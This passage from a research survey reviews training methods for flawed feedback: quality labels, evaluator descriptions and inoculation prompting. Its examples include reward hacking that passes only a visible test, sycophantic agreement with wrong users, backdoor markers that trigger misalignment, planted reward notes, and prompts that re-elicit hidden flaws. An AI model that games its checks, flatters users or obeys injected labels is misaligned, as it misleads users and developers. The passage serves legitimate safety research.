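| Ignore quality | 1,000 | 40% |
| Filter out the poor answers | 400 | 100% |
| Conditional training | 1,000 | 100% with the label "good", 0% with the label "poor" |

Filtering and conditional training do equally well here, because p(answer | prompt, good) describes exactly the answers that a filter would keep. Conditional training can only do better by learning something else useful from the 600 poor answers, which may describe symptoms correctly or explain how to take a painkiller. A filter discards this information along with the bad advice. However, a model trained on the poor answers can still recommend antibiotics, and will do so if someone supplies the label "poor".

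Neither method corrects wrong labels. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, the answers marked "good" include 360 correct and 60 wrong answers, so both methods produce a model that is right 86% of the time. If the person who labels the answers likes flattery, the model will learn to flatter when asked for "good" answers.

A preference pair can supply one example for each label, with the chosen answer labeled "good" and the rejected one "poor". But raters often choose the less bad of two bad answers, and this scheme would still label that answer "good".

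A model trained without labels still picks up differences in quality, but it has to guess which kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe this with a formula that, for answers, becomes

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{label}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{label}) \; p(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The last factor, the model's guess about quality, depends on the prompt. A carefully written question might make good answers 80% likely and a sloppy one only 20%, so two users with the same cold would get different advice. Supplying the quality label removes this factor.

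### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an influential test of the idea in pretraining. The researchers trained small models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of web text or program code. Automatic scorers rated each sentence or line for offensive language, personal details such as email addresses, or breaches of a style guide for code. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" token in front of each sentence or line, depending on its score. When they used the model, they began its input with the "good" token.

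The average offensiveness score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. Across the three tasks, conditional training offered the most consistent trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and retaining general ability. Filtering was competitive and produced code with fewer style violations.

The results for coding ability were mixed. The filtered model's predictions differed most from those of a much stronger model, which suggests that it lost the most ability. But on a programming test that allowed 100 attempts per problem, it was the only alternative that did as well as ordinary training.

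Labels worked better the earlier Korbak and colleagues introduced them. The score for personal details, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels from the halfway point, and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. Preference training comes after pretraining, so this result suggests that labels on preference data would have less effect than labels from the start.

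The experiment cannot show what happens when labels are wrong, because the same scorers labelled the training data and scored the results. If the scorer for offensive language failed to detect some insult, the model could have learned to write it after the "good" token without lowering its score.

Filtering has a clearer advantage when a developer wants the model to lack an ability altogether. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this by removing medical content from pretraining data. For their largest models, filtering out individual tokens slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would. They also found that filtering can still work when some labels are wrong, if pretraining uses enough computing power. Conditional training would leave the medical knowledge in the model, where anyone who found the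 right label could use it.

### What a web address contributes

Quality scores cost money, but most web pages already come with an address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. Their method, MeCo, uses addresses for the first 90% of training and plain documents for the last 10%, so that the model also learns to work without an address. They compared versions of a model with 1.6 billion parameters by its average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning:

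| Label on the documents | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| None | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Site address, removed for the last 10% | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Random string for each address, removed for the last 10% | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org", removed for the last 10% | 160 billion | 56.2 |
| Topic written by another model, removed for the last 10% | 160 billion | 56.6 |
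| Site address throughout, but none in the tests | 160 billion | 50.3 |

With addresses, the model matched ordinary training using 33% less data. The random strings worked just as well, so the benefit cannot have come from what the model had already learned about a site's name. Marking which documents came from the same place was enough. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or may only organize what it learns by source, regardless of quality.

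The last row shows a drawback of labels. A model that had always seen an address did much worse than an ordinary model when tested without one. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) points to a likely cause. It used artificial languages with a known structure and found that labels can make a model worse at inferring hidden context from a short prompt.

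Addresses also let the researchers steer the finished model. On a test of common sense, without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved the answers to some questions. A random string for a new site could not do this, because the model could not guess what kind of text the string stood for. A developer who wants to name a better source than any in the data therefore needs labels with meaning.

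Addresses raised the score by one point. Gao and colleagues trained only one model in each setting, although they present evidence that runs vary little. A model they trained on documents selected by a quality classifier scored 56.0, but this is a weak test of filtering because the same classifier had already filtered the original dataset. They did not test whether labels stopped the model from learning false claims on unreliable sites, and they did not study preference training.

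Direct quality labels have a mixed record in pretraining. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores made no noticeable difference. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tried finer scores and found that a model given scores to one decimal place needed only 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, about the same saving as with addresses, while rounding the scores to whole numbers eliminated the saving.

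Fan and colleagues conclude that labels must be fine-grained to help. However, their dataset excluded every document that scored below 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, so the coarse label, a rounded score, could only separate good text from slightly better text. A coarse label might help more in a dataset that still contained its worst documents.

### When "high" is not the best label

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Introspective X Training* that what a model learns from a label may differ from what the label's name suggests. They had a language model rate documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and concision, and put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of each document. When they trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labelling only some of the mathematics and code raised its average score on eight tests from 43.1 to 48.7.

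They also trained separate models for mathematics and programming and tried every label at use:

| Label supplied at use | School mathematics | Short programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no label | 43.9% | 49.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 40.1% |
| High | 49.4% | 50.3% |
| Medium-high | 49.1% | 56.6% |
| Medium | 52.1% | 59.6% |
| Medium-low | 48.5% | 60.6% |
| Low | 28.7% | 58.5% |

The label "low" clearly hurt performance in mathematics, but for programs it beat "high" by eight points. Only about 3.5% of the code was labeled "high", and much of it followed a few templates. The ratings depended more on polish and educational value than on whether a program ran. Given the label "high", the model more often tried to load software libraries that were missing from the test machine.

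In another test, a model given the label "high" replaced the required function names with more descriptive ones in 58% of its programs, and nearly all of those programs failed. When it kept the required name, it did slightly better than without a label. The model had learned to associate the label with everything that highly rated code had in common, including long names.

Cui and colleagues report the result for whichever label did best on each test. The comparison is fair because they gave the ordinary model the same choice of labels. But a developer would need checked answers to find the best label, including for preference data. If raters reward both accuracy and flattery, a "good" label will produce some of each, and no setting of a single quality label can separate them.

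### Labels that describe the evaluator

A label could instead describe the person who judged the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) is the closest existing test of labels on imperfect feedback. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator, including their flaws. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator in the prompt. The researchers hope that the model will attribute the flaws in the feedback to the described evaluator, and stop reproducing them when the description changes.

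Quality labels are meant to help with the "human simulator" that Christiano and colleagues described, a model that predicts what a person would believe instead of reporting the truth. If the label describes an evaluator who makes no mistakes, predicting that evaluator's verdict gives the same answer as reporting the truth.

The first experiment used demonstrations, not preference pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered political prompts from one of four editorial perspectives: strongly or moderately progressive, or strongly or moderately conservative. Under a progressive label, progressive prompts got strong answers and conservative prompts got weak ones. Under a conservative label, the pattern was reversed. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,300 of these answers in three ways: without labels, with the correct labels, and with the labels shuffled at random. When using the trained models,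 they described the evaluator as "UNBIASED", a label that never appeared in training.

A smaller Claude model then compared the answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts that took opposite political sides. Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which it classified the answers as showing no favouritism.

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
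| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Before this training | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Correct labels raised even-handedness by 15 points. Shuffled labels had no such effect, so the gain did not come just from having more text in the prompt. But because shuffled labels carry no information, a model trained on them may learn to ignore all labels, including the word "UNBIASED". The control therefore doesn't show how much a simple request for balance could help a model that hadn't learned to ignore it.

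The untrained model was the most even-handed. Training on the biased answers lowered its score by 32 points, and correct labels recovered just under half of that loss. A developer who cared only about even-handedness should therefore have skipped the training. The researchers point out that the untrained model can't show whether labels help with biased data, because it wasn't trained on any. Labels would be worth using if the biased answers also taught the model something valuable, but the only such benefit the experiment measured was a lower refusal rate.

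The same family of models wrote the training answers and judged the results, so the researchers take the figures to show only the direction of the effect.

### A reward for agreeing with wrong sums

The second experiment used reinforcement learning and a reward that the researchers programmed themselves. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition, which is wrong half the time, and asks Qwen2.5-7B whether it is correct. The label states how suggestible the evaluator is, from 0% to 100%. If the user is right, the model earns a reward only by saying so. If the user is wrong, the reward depends on the label:

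| Label | Used in training? | Reward for agreeing with a wrong sum | Reward for correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | 0 | 1 |
| 33% | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| 67% | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | Yes | 1.5 | 1 |

The labels ranged from 33% to 100% in training, but the researchers set the label to 0% when they used the trained models. They trained nine models for each condition, which differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run.

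| Model | Sycophancy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Sycophancy here appears to mean the share of all answers in which the model wrongly agreed, since the two figures for the untrained model add up to 100%. Only half of the sums were wrong, so the model trained without labels agreed with about 96% of the wrong ones. The model trained with correct labels agreed with about 43% of them.

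The average of 21.6% combines two very different outcomes. Six of the nine models learned to follow the label, while the other three remained sycophantic, as they were before training. If those three ended up close to the untrained model, the other six must have averaged roughly 10%. The method worked well for those six, but a developer would need checked answers to tell which models it had worked for.

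The reward also explains why training without labels did not help. Averaged over all the labels, agreeing with a wrong sum earned exactly 1, the same as correcting it, so a model that agreed with everybody earned as much as one that was always right. Labels separated the cases where correcting the sum earned more than agreeing from the cases where it did not. Provenance labels could similarly keep the judgements of a physician and a general rater from cancelling out. Adding a strict label at use did not help the models trained without labels or with shuffled ones, which remained sycophantic at every setting.

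### How far can a model go beyond its evaluators?

In both experiments, the label used after training described an evaluator that the model had never encountered. To respond correctly, the model had to learn a rule, such as that less suggestible evaluators reward agreement less, and apply it to the new evaluator. When the researchers varied the labelled suggestibility from 0% to 100%, false agreement rose with it, as expected if the model had learned such a rule. Fu and colleagues' models similarly extended a pattern when they became unhelpful for years that had not appeared in training.

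However, the models had to extrapolate less than it sounds. In the political experiment, the unseen evaluator was midway between progressive and conservative evaluators with opposite biases. In the arithmetic experiment, 0% was outside the training range, but correcting the user was already rewarded more at every label below 67%. Half of the training examples therefore rewarded the behaviour the researchers wanted, and the model only had to continue it at lower labels.

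A harder test would use only labels above 67%, so that every evaluator in training preferred agreement. The model would never have received a higher reward for telling the truth, so it would have to infer that a strict evaluator would prefer it. Neither experiment covers this situation, which arises when all raters share a mistake.

The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it during training at a label of about 17%. That label was inside the held-out range, so the final result was not entirely independent of the unseen labels. There are only 81 one-digit additions, so the test measured how the models responded to new labels on familiar sums.

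*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses two objections to the method. One is that the labels will contain mistakes too. The researchers answer that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback. This is plausible for a known weakness, such as a liking for flattery, but less convincing for a misconception nobody has noticed. Even then, a general description such as "no medical training" might let a model work out which mistakes to expect.

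The other objection is that a model may not interpret the description of an ideal evaluator literally. Suppose a dataset labels hurried contractors as an "expert panel". The model could learn that "expert panel" means those contractors, and then treat "flawless expert panel" as another exaggeration. The researchers expect a model to interpret the description literally at least to some extent, but are unsure how serious this problem is.

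With preference pairs, a developer could put a description of the evaluator before each prompt, then train a reward model or use DPO as usual. The prompt would still include a description when the model is used, whereas inoculation prompting removes its request for the unwanted behaviour after training. Nobody has yet shown that such evaluator labels work with preference pairs.

### When a label gives away the answer

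Conditional training depends on a model following its labels, but a model can follow them too closely. In Jia and Wu's experiments (November 2026), some models were trained with "(Reward: 5)" beside every correct option. When that note appeared beside a wrong option, these models chose it 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained without notes.

Every training answer was correct, so checking the answers would not have revealed the problem. An ordinary test would not have revealed it either, since the models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly without the notes. The damage was easier to see on mathematics questions, where accuracy without notes was 32–41% for models whose notes had always been right in training, compared with 81–87% for models whose notes had been right half the time.

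The model relied more on the notes when they were more reliable in training. In a test with school science questions, Qwen3-8B followed misplaced notes 5% of the time if the notes had been right for half of the training questions, and 95% of the time if they had always been right. On the mathematics questions, reliance rose most sharply when the notes were right roughly 86–94% of the time. A model can therefore learn to follow an excellent quality score instead of solving the task, though a noisy score may do little harm of this kind.

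A few marked examples can be enough to change how a model responds to notes. Qwen3's accuracy with misleading notes was 50% when about 61 of 6,000 training questions carried notes, compared with 67% in a separate run without any. Its accuracy was 10% when 10% of the training questions carried notes. These were single runs with different numbers of test questions, so the size of the first drop is uncertain.

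Qwen3 also followed labels it had not seen in training. It chose wrong options labeled "Quality: High" 80% of the time, and wrong options labeled with a made-up reward model score 86% of the time. Telling it at inference time to ignore the label made almost no difference. Adding the label "(Correct answer)" usually did override the other label, but this only shows that one label can override another.

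In the weaker of the two DPO results, the marked wrong letter scored highest on 62% of the questions. This result needs some caution because the model tended to score option A highest even without notes. When the marked wrong option was not A, the model still chose it 52–58% of the time. Jia and Wu could not measure accuracy in finished answers because these models began to reason and ran out of space.

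### Which labels are risky for preference pairs?

The danger depends on whether the label alone reveals which answer won:

| Label | Example | Does it reveal the winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Score beside each answer | A: 2/10, B: 9/10 | Nearly always |
| Verdict on the pair | "A reviewer confirmed answer B" | Yes |
| Evaluator of the pair | "General rater without medical training" | Not by itself, since it applies to both answers |
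| Evaluator chosen because of the first verdict | "Physician", brought in only when a general rater chose the longer answer | Possibly, in combination with length |

A reward model trained with the first two labels could rank its training pairs perfectly without reading the answers. Burns and colleagues saw something similar. When a sentence in the prompt revealed the weak supervisor's judgment, the student model stopped correcting the supervisor's mistakes.

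The problem in the last row is easier to overlook. If physicians see only pairs in which a general rater chose the longer answer, and they often overrule that choice, the shorter answer will tend to win in pairs labeled "physician". The reward model could then learn to prefer short answers whenever that label appears, without learning anything about medicine. Assigning pairs to evaluators at random would prevent this.

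A quality label in front of a single demonstration is less of a problem, because conditional training is meant to make the model follow it. The risk is that someone else supplies the label. Any user can type "Judgement by a physician" into a prompt, and a web page the model reads could contain "Quality: High". Castillo and colleagues address this by giving the model a separate input for labels, which ordinary text cannot change. Their 3-billion-parameter model, trained with 844 kinds of label for the content and style of the text that follows, resisted hostile prompts better than open models of similar size. They have not tested the design with labels about raters.

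### Checking what a model does with its labels

Jia and Wu propose an audit that changes only the labels. Developers first list every label the model can see, including scores and ratings that nobody meant as instructions. For each label, they then test the model on questions with known answers when the label is removed, on the correct option, on a wrong option, and on every option.

The last condition, which puts the high reward beside every option, can reveal a failure that the others miss. Qwen3 and Llama still answered 80% and 74% of questions correctly, but Gemma's accuracy fell to 37%. Gemma did well without any notes, but could not rely on its own knowledge when the notes favored no option.

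For preference pairs, a developer could adapt the audit by swapping the scores beside two answers, or by changing the label from "general rater" to "physician" while leaving the pair unchanged. On the question about antibiotics for a cold, switching to "physician" should move the accurate answer ahead of the flattering one. If one answer in a pair ignores the question, a general rater and a physician would both reject it, so the ranking should stay the same. If that ranking also changes, the reward model has learned something from the label other than medical knowledge.

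## Does asking for the flaw during training stop it from spreading?

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains the model on the flawed answers, and removes the request before anyone uses the model. The aim is for the model to show the flaw only when asked. A quality label instead names the behaviour the developer wants and stays in the prompt when people use the model, as do the evaluator descriptions in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*.

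Nearly all the evidence comes from demonstrations or from reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Very little of it comes from preference pairs.

### Code that passes only one test

Suppose a programming exercise asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers, and the prompt shows one test, in which the list 1, 2, 3 should give 6. A function that always returns 6 passes this test but fails almost any other. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the task.

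In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B on Python solutions that all cheated in this way. To inoculate the model, they added a sentence to each training prompt asking for code that passes the visible test but gives wrong results for anything else. They then tested the model on new exercises without that sentence, counting a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests.

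The inoculated model cheated less and solved more exercises than a model trained on the same solutions without the request. With two of the four requests tested, it solved more exercises than it had before training. The researchers think the cheating solutions still taught it correct Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

Two controls suggest that the content of the request matters. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the language C#, worked much worse. Ordinary training followed by a request for a general solution when the model was used also did worse than all four inoculation prompts.

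### Why a request might protect the model's default

If the prompt already asks for code that cheats, a model that follows instructions will write it without being trained to. The training examples then put little pressure on the model to change how it responds to ordinary prompts. Slocum and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why an instruction to pretend kept their models from believing false facts.

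Wichers and colleagues express the idea as a formula:

$$\text{change in the default} = k \times (T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{request}})$$

Here $T_{\text{data}}$ is how strongly the training answers show the flaw, and $T_{\text{request}}$ is how strongly the untrained model shows it when asked. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the request. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery, the training answers score 90, and k is 1:

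| Request in the training prompts | Flattery before training, with the request | Change from training | Flattery after training, without the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | +80 | 90 |
| Mild | 50 | +40 | 50 |
| Strong | 90 | 0 | 10 |

For the same reason, a request that also brings out a wanted trait will keep the model from learning that trait. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers while asking for brevity, it learned nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But when the answers were empathetic and playful and the prompt asked for playfulness, the model learned neither, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Asking for flattery during training could likewise keep a model from learning some kindness.

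The formula assumes that training makes the model match its data completely and that k is constant. In 32 measurements of different traits, k was close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes.

### Four kinds of flawed data

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on four tasks, all with demonstrations. They also measured how strongly each request brought out the flaw before training and correlated this with how well the request protected the model. The first row of the table is for Mixtral Instruct, a second model they trained on the programming exercises.

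| Model and task | Flaw in the training data | Inoculation prompt | Result without the request | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct, Python exercises | Code passes only the visible test | Make the visible test pass, and nothing else | Slightly more correct solutions than before training | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, rating restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambiance always have high ratings | Reviews about ambiance have higher ratings | Best request restored most of the lost accuracy | 0.90 |
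| Gemma 2B Instruct, greatest common divisors | The user is always right, so the model always agrees | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong users, usually at a small cost in accuracy | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2-7B, replies to Reddit posts | Replies are persuasive but abusive | Write a mean reply | Less abuse with four of five requests, and slightly more persuasive replies | 0.69 |

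For the restaurant reviews, the researchers reversed the link between ambiance and ratings in the test, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. Requests that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse than those that named ambiance.

The correlations let researchers compare requests without training a model on each one, but not very reliably. A correlation of 0.90 accounts for about 81% of the variation in protection, and one of 0.57 for only 32%. In the divisor task, three requests produced a lot of agreement with wrong users before training but gave little protection. Requests that didn't increase agreement before training never worked, so the measure is better for ruling out bad requests than for finding the best one.

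Qwen-2-7B is harder for the theory to explain. None of the programming requests made it cheat before training, so the formula predicts no protection, yet the requests did protect it. The model had not learned to follow instructions before training but did so during it, so the requests may have begun to work partway through.

Small changes in the wording of the request can have large effects. In the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Asking the model to praise the user during training reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers. Flattery in preference data combines both, so requesting only one may leave the other in place.

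The flaw doesn't have to be in every example. When Wichers and colleagues added requests for the flaw to data without it, performance on the tasks did not fall significantly, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

### Spanish, capital letters and malice

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently in a study also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt during training said "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

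They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. They used three datasets, which contained insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment with all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, probably because the prompt described malice in general. Inoculation may therefore stop a flaw from spreading without removing it.

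A similar prompt also reduced the effect of a planted error. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a marker in the user's message, with 6,000 examples of secure code. Without inoculation, the trained model became misaligned when the marker was present. They prevented most of this by adding a system prompt to every example that told the model to be malicious only when "an unusual token" appeared. A prompt that asked for malice without mentioning a token was much less effective. A developer would therefore have to suspect that a marker exists, but would not have to know what it is or which examples contain it.

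The request can also rely on something the model learned recently. In another experiment, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct request for capitals.

### Would any fixed prompt do the same?

The results might have a simpler explanation. If the same sentence precedes every training example, a model may tie everything it learns to that sentence, regardless of its meaning. Removing the sentence would then suppress the flaw along with everything else the model learned. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) examined seven inoculation experiments and found that training with a fixed but arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent.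 It could not determine how much of inoculation's effect this explains, and the amount seemed to depend strongly on the experiment.

They also tried varying the wording of the request across examples, so the model couldn't depend on a single sentence. This sometimes restored good behaviour that inoculation had suppressed, but it often made inoculation much less effective against the flaw.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that arbitrary prompts gave little protection. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and scored how malicious it became. With fixed prompts made of random sentences, the model still acquired 97% as much of the trait as it did without protection. With neutral instructions, it acquired 95% as much. Tan and colleagues had also found that a prompt worded much like an effective one gave no protection if it didn't ask for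 the flaw.

Grant and colleagues also found that requests for malice made the malicious answers easier to predict and reduced the part of the training update that pushes the model towards malice to nearly zero, as the proposed mechanism implies. But inoculation still worked when they removed that part, so the reduction cannot be the whole explanation.

Their other results do partly support the fixed-prompt explanation. After training on sycophantic data, the model scored 94.1 out of 100 for sycophancy with no request, 41.1 when each example had one of three requests, and 5.6 on average when all examples had the same request. But in the experiment on malice, a single request also kept the model from learning to write in capitals, a harmless habit in the same data. With three requests, the model wrote 54.8% of its text in capitals, compared with 99.4% with no request. Repeating the same request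 seems to suppress both flaws and harmless habits more than varying it does.

A test of inoculation should include an unrelated prompt of similar length for comparison, and measure whether the model still learns what the data should teach it. Otherwise, inoculation could appear to work only because the model learned less overall.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from, so asking it to cheat can make it cheat more often during training. Demonstrations, by contrast, stay the same regardless of the prompt.

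The results vary widely. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with a sentence that pointed to a loophole in the test. Both models exploited the loophole almost 100% of the time during training, but almost never after the sentence was removed. In the coding experiment of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without inoculation cheated 49.8% of the time under the system prompt from its training. An inoculated model cheated between 23.3% and 45.1% of the time, depending on the system prompt, with margins of error of 10 to 17 percentage points.

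*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) cites a more encouraging result from MacDiarmid et al. (2025), who found that inoculation in production training reduced by 75–90% the emergent misalignment that followed from reward hacking. This doesn't contradict the weaker results on cheating, because it measures how far the damage spread rather than how often the model cheated. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

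### Prompts that bring the flaw back

An inoculated model can still produce the flaw, and a user may trigger it by accident. Tan and colleagues found that even the system prompt "You write secure code" made models misaligned after they had been inoculated during training on insecure code.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured how strong such triggers can be. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of bad advice, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the inoculation prompt. Without a system prompt, the trained models gave misaligned answers to 1.2% of unrelated questions, but restoring the training prompt raised the rate to 48.1%. Less direct prompts, such as ones asking for unusual tips, also raised it.

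To find out which prompts trigger the flaw, the researchers compared the model's activations just before it answered each prompt with those from its inoculated training examples. The more similar the activations, the more strongly the prompt brought the flaw back, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Similarity in the prompts' meaning, measured by a separate text model, predicted triggers less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, on capital letters, the correlations for activation similarity were 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity in meaning did not predict triggers. Developers could use activation similarity to decide which prompts to test first, although these results do not prove that similar activations cause the flaw to return.

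Other methods besides inoculation can hide a flaw this way. Kwon and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues, who found similar triggers both after mixing bad data with good data and after further training on good data.

The phrases likely to trigger flattery are ones that users already say. A model inoculated with "Tell the user that their plan is good" might flatter again when a user writes "Please tell me this is a good plan", a situation where an honest answer matters. Nobody appears to have tested this.

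### Making the trigger harder to reach

One remedy is to show the model what to do when the prompt doesn't ask for the flaw. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, call their version stratified inoculation prompting. It needs a small set of examples without the flaw, 5% of the data in their main experiments. They paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them to make up 25% of the training examples. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

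In all six of their experiments, including one on sycophancy, the flaw appeared less often under prompts that did not request it than after plain inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the good behaviour. Repeating the 5% of clean examples worked about as well as having 25% or 50% clean examples without repetition. Putting flawed examples in the clean set made the flaw appear much more often, while giving clean examples the inoculation prompt made little difference. A developer should therefore put an example in the clean set only when confident that it is clean.

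After this training, the request still triggers the flaw. Riché and colleagues replace the request with an adapter, a small set of additional weights, which they train on data that show only the flaw. They attach this adapter and keep it fixed while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, then discard the first. Because the first adapter already produces the flaw, the second can fit the mixed data without learning as much of it.

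Adapters can work even when asking for a flaw does not bring it out. Riché and colleagues tested three such flaws: answers in a cipher the model did not know, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and sycophancy in a model that followed instructions poorly. On these tasks, adapters were among the best methods and plain inoculation was among the worst. The simplest adapter also left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than plain inoculation. Across all nine experiments, however, it preserved less of the good behaviour, and the margins of error were too wide to tell how large the overall improvement was.

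Africa and Holmes use a word that users cannot type. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the flaw. They then use the token as the whole inoculation prompt and delete it before release. They compared this with the stratified method in tests on harmful advice and unpopular tastes, leaving out cases where the comparison was uninformative. Typing the English inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 12–32% of the time after stratified training and at most 8% after token training.

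The results were less consistent for other flaws. These are the rates for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Flaw and prompt at use | No inoculation | Stratified prompts | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating code, not requested | 96.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Cheating code, requested | 96.1% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Agreeing with a wrong user, not requested | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| Agreeing with a wrong user, requested | 73.2% | 50.3% | 61.5% |

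The token worked well against cheating but barely reduced sycophancy, the flaw most relevant to preference data. It also offers limited protection against someone who has the model's weights. In one model, an automated search for trigger texts brought the harmful advice back almost as strongly as after stratified training. In another, the advice came back about half as strongly, and the search failed on Qwen.

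In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first taught a 120-billion-parameter model the meaning of a new token, using documents about AI systems that misbehave only when the token is present. They then trained the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. On average, this lowered the rate of risky advice by 31.5 percentage points and broader misalignment by 20.25 points. The same system prompt without the earlier documents had no such effect, which is further evidence that not every fixed prompt works. But the method did not beat ordinary inoculation and was unreliable in a smaller model and a larger one, and similar prompts could still trigger the flaw.

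### What a developer has to know about the flaw

Inoculation needs only a description of the flaw, because the developer can put the same request in front of every example, whereas conditional training needs a quality label for each one. This saves a lot of work when the developer knows that raters favour flattery but not which of their labels it affected.

The training prompt must ask for the right flaw, and the model should be able to produce that flaw on request before training. Developers also need a way to measure the flaw so they can compare candidate prompts. These conditions are easier to meet for excessive length or praise than for a misconception that the developers share with the raters. For example, if everyone on the team believes that antibiotics cure colds, nobody will write a prompt asking for that mistake.

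A general request might cover errors that nobody has identified. The prompt about a malicious assistant worked for several kinds of data, including tastes in art, which are not malicious. A developer could similarly ask for "the answer that an uninformed rater would prefer". However, specific requests worked better than vague ones for the restaurant reviews, and a general request could bring out the raters' mistakes only if the model could predict them.

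### Inoculation with preference pairs

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried inoculation with DPO on Dolci, an open preference dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to show traits such as overconfidence, conflict avoidance and a habit of mentioning goblins. For 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they wrote a chosen answer with the trait and a neutral rejected answer, and they added the trait to 5% of the earlier demonstrations. Inoculation substantially reduced these traits, some more than others.

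Inoculation did not work reliably on a flaw that was already in the data. Some Dolci pairs reward answers that comply with harmful requests, and models refused fewer such requests after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues could not get consistent improvements from inoculation, and often got none, so they left it out of their reported results on this problem. The most consistent method subtracted a score for the unwanted feature from the reward. Inoculation may have failed because a prompt asking for compliance had little effect on a starting model that tended to refuse harmful requests. Riché and colleagues had the same difficulty with hate speech.

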